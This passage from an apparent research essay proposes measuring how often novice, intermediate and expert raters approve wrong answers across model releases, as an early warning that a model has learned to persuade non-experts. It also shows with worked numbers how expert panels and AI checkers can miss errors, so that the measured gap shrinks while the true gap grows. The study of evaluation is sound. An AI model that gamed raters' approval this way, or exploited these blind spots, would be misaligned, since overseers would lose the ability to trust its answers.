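False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem than missed cases, because the novices' rate also rises when a model merely loses its obvious errors. Suppose 10 out of 100 releases involve learned persuasion, and the novices' rate rises noticeably in 8 of them. If it also rises in 18 of the other 90, only 8 of the 26 alarms are right, and developers would soon ignore them. If a follow-up test, such as planting the same error in both releases, cut the false alarms from 18 to 4 and kept all the real ones, two thirds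 of the alarms would be right.

Researchers have little time to study a model before its successor appears. Arena's changelog shows Claude Opus 4.8 joining the text ranking on June 6, 2026, Opus 5 on July 27 and Opus 5.5 on September 25. A study that took two months to recruit specialists, write reference answers and collect ratings would report on each model at about the time the next one came out. For the results to be useful before a release, researchers have to prepare the raters and questions in advance, and developers have to let raters see versions of the model that are still in training.

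Nobody knows yet how well such a warning would work. Estimating its lead time and rate of false alarms would require data on what happened to the experts' rate after past releases in which the novices' rate rose, and one case like Grok 4.1 is not enough.

### Reading the four possible patterns

A study that measures false approval rates for the same rater groups across two model releases can produce several patterns, each with more than one explanation.

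| Change in false approval rates | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Only novices' rate rises | The model has learned to persuade non-experts; its remaining errors need more expertise to notice; novices have become more trusting |
| All groups' rates rise | Errors have become more convincing to everyone; the new questions are harder to check; an earlier warning among novices went unnoticed |
| Only experts' rate rises | The model has learned from experts' approval; experts are checking less carefully; novices already approved nearly everything |
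| No group's rate rises | Errors are no more convincing than before; the study is too small to detect a change; the reference panel is missing the new errors |

Only the first pattern matches the warning in the hypothesis, but an ordinary improvement in the model can also produce that pattern most easily. A good next step is to check whether novices also approve more errors in total.

When the rates rise in every group, the order in which the groups changed matters more than their final rates. Two releases may be too far apart to show which group changed first, but testing the versions in between could settle it. A rise of the same size on the z scale in every group would suggest harder questions or more polished writing rather than anything aimed at novices.

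A developer that tested only novices to save money could easily miss a rise among experts alone. Such a rise is most likely when experts supply the ratings for training, or when the novices' rate is already at its ceiling. Checking the novices' starting rate is a quick way to tell these two cases apart.

The last pattern is the most reassuring and perhaps the easiest to misread. It can result from low statistical power, or from errors that nobody in the study can recognize, including the people who wrote the reference answers.

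### When experts can no longer check the answers

Even a separate reference panel with plenty of time can catch only the errors that experts know enough to recognize. It marks the rest as correct, so the gap between approval and correctness seems to disappear for those answers.

Suppose 70 of a model's 100 answers are correct in each of two releases. A panel can recognize 20 of the 30 errors in the first release but only 5 of the 30 in the next. Expert raters approve every correct answer, every error the panel can't recognize, and a tenth of the errors it can.

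| | First release | Next release |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 70 | 70 |
| Correct according to the panel | 80 | 95 |
| Approved by expert raters | 82 | 95.5 |
| Measured gap (points) | 2 | 0.5 |
| True gap (points) | 12 | 25.5 |

The true gap more than doubles while the measured gap falls almost to zero. The model also appears much more accurate than before. Hiring more experts wouldn't help, because they would all miss the same errors.

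Arena uses AI agents to check claims and argues that models are increasingly better at this than people. That is probably true when the answer is already on the web. But the agents judge claims against credible published sources, so they can't settle questions that nobody has answered yet. AI checkers may also be biased. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Checking a claim against a source should allow less of this favoritism than choosing the better answer, but it would still be wise to use a checker from a different company and have people audit a sample.

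Machine-checked proofs, where available, are a more reliable standard of correctness because the result doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the proof. Researchers could ask a model to argue in ordinary language that a mathematical statement is true or false, and have novices, intermediates and experts judge the argument. A checked proof of the statement or its negation would then show whether the model's conclusion was right. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the question in ordinary language. Raters should judge the conclusion separately from the reasoning, because a correct conclusion can rest on a bad argument.

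An answer can be correct even if no one has found a formal proof of it, so the study has to be limited to statements that someone has proved or disproved. These may be easier than the ones left out.

For most other subjects, the best replacement is the eventual outcome. Raters can judge a model's prediction about an experiment, an election or the course of a disease, and the result will show whether the prediction was right. If a model gives a probability, researchers need many predictions to score it, since an event with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. Advice is harder to score because people may not follow it, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

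Waiting for outcomes also uses up the lead time that an early warning is meant to provide. Researchers can avoid much of the delay by asking about results that are known but not yet public, such as those of a finished but unpublished experiment. Neither the model nor the raters can look up the answers, and the reference answers are ready when the ratings come in.
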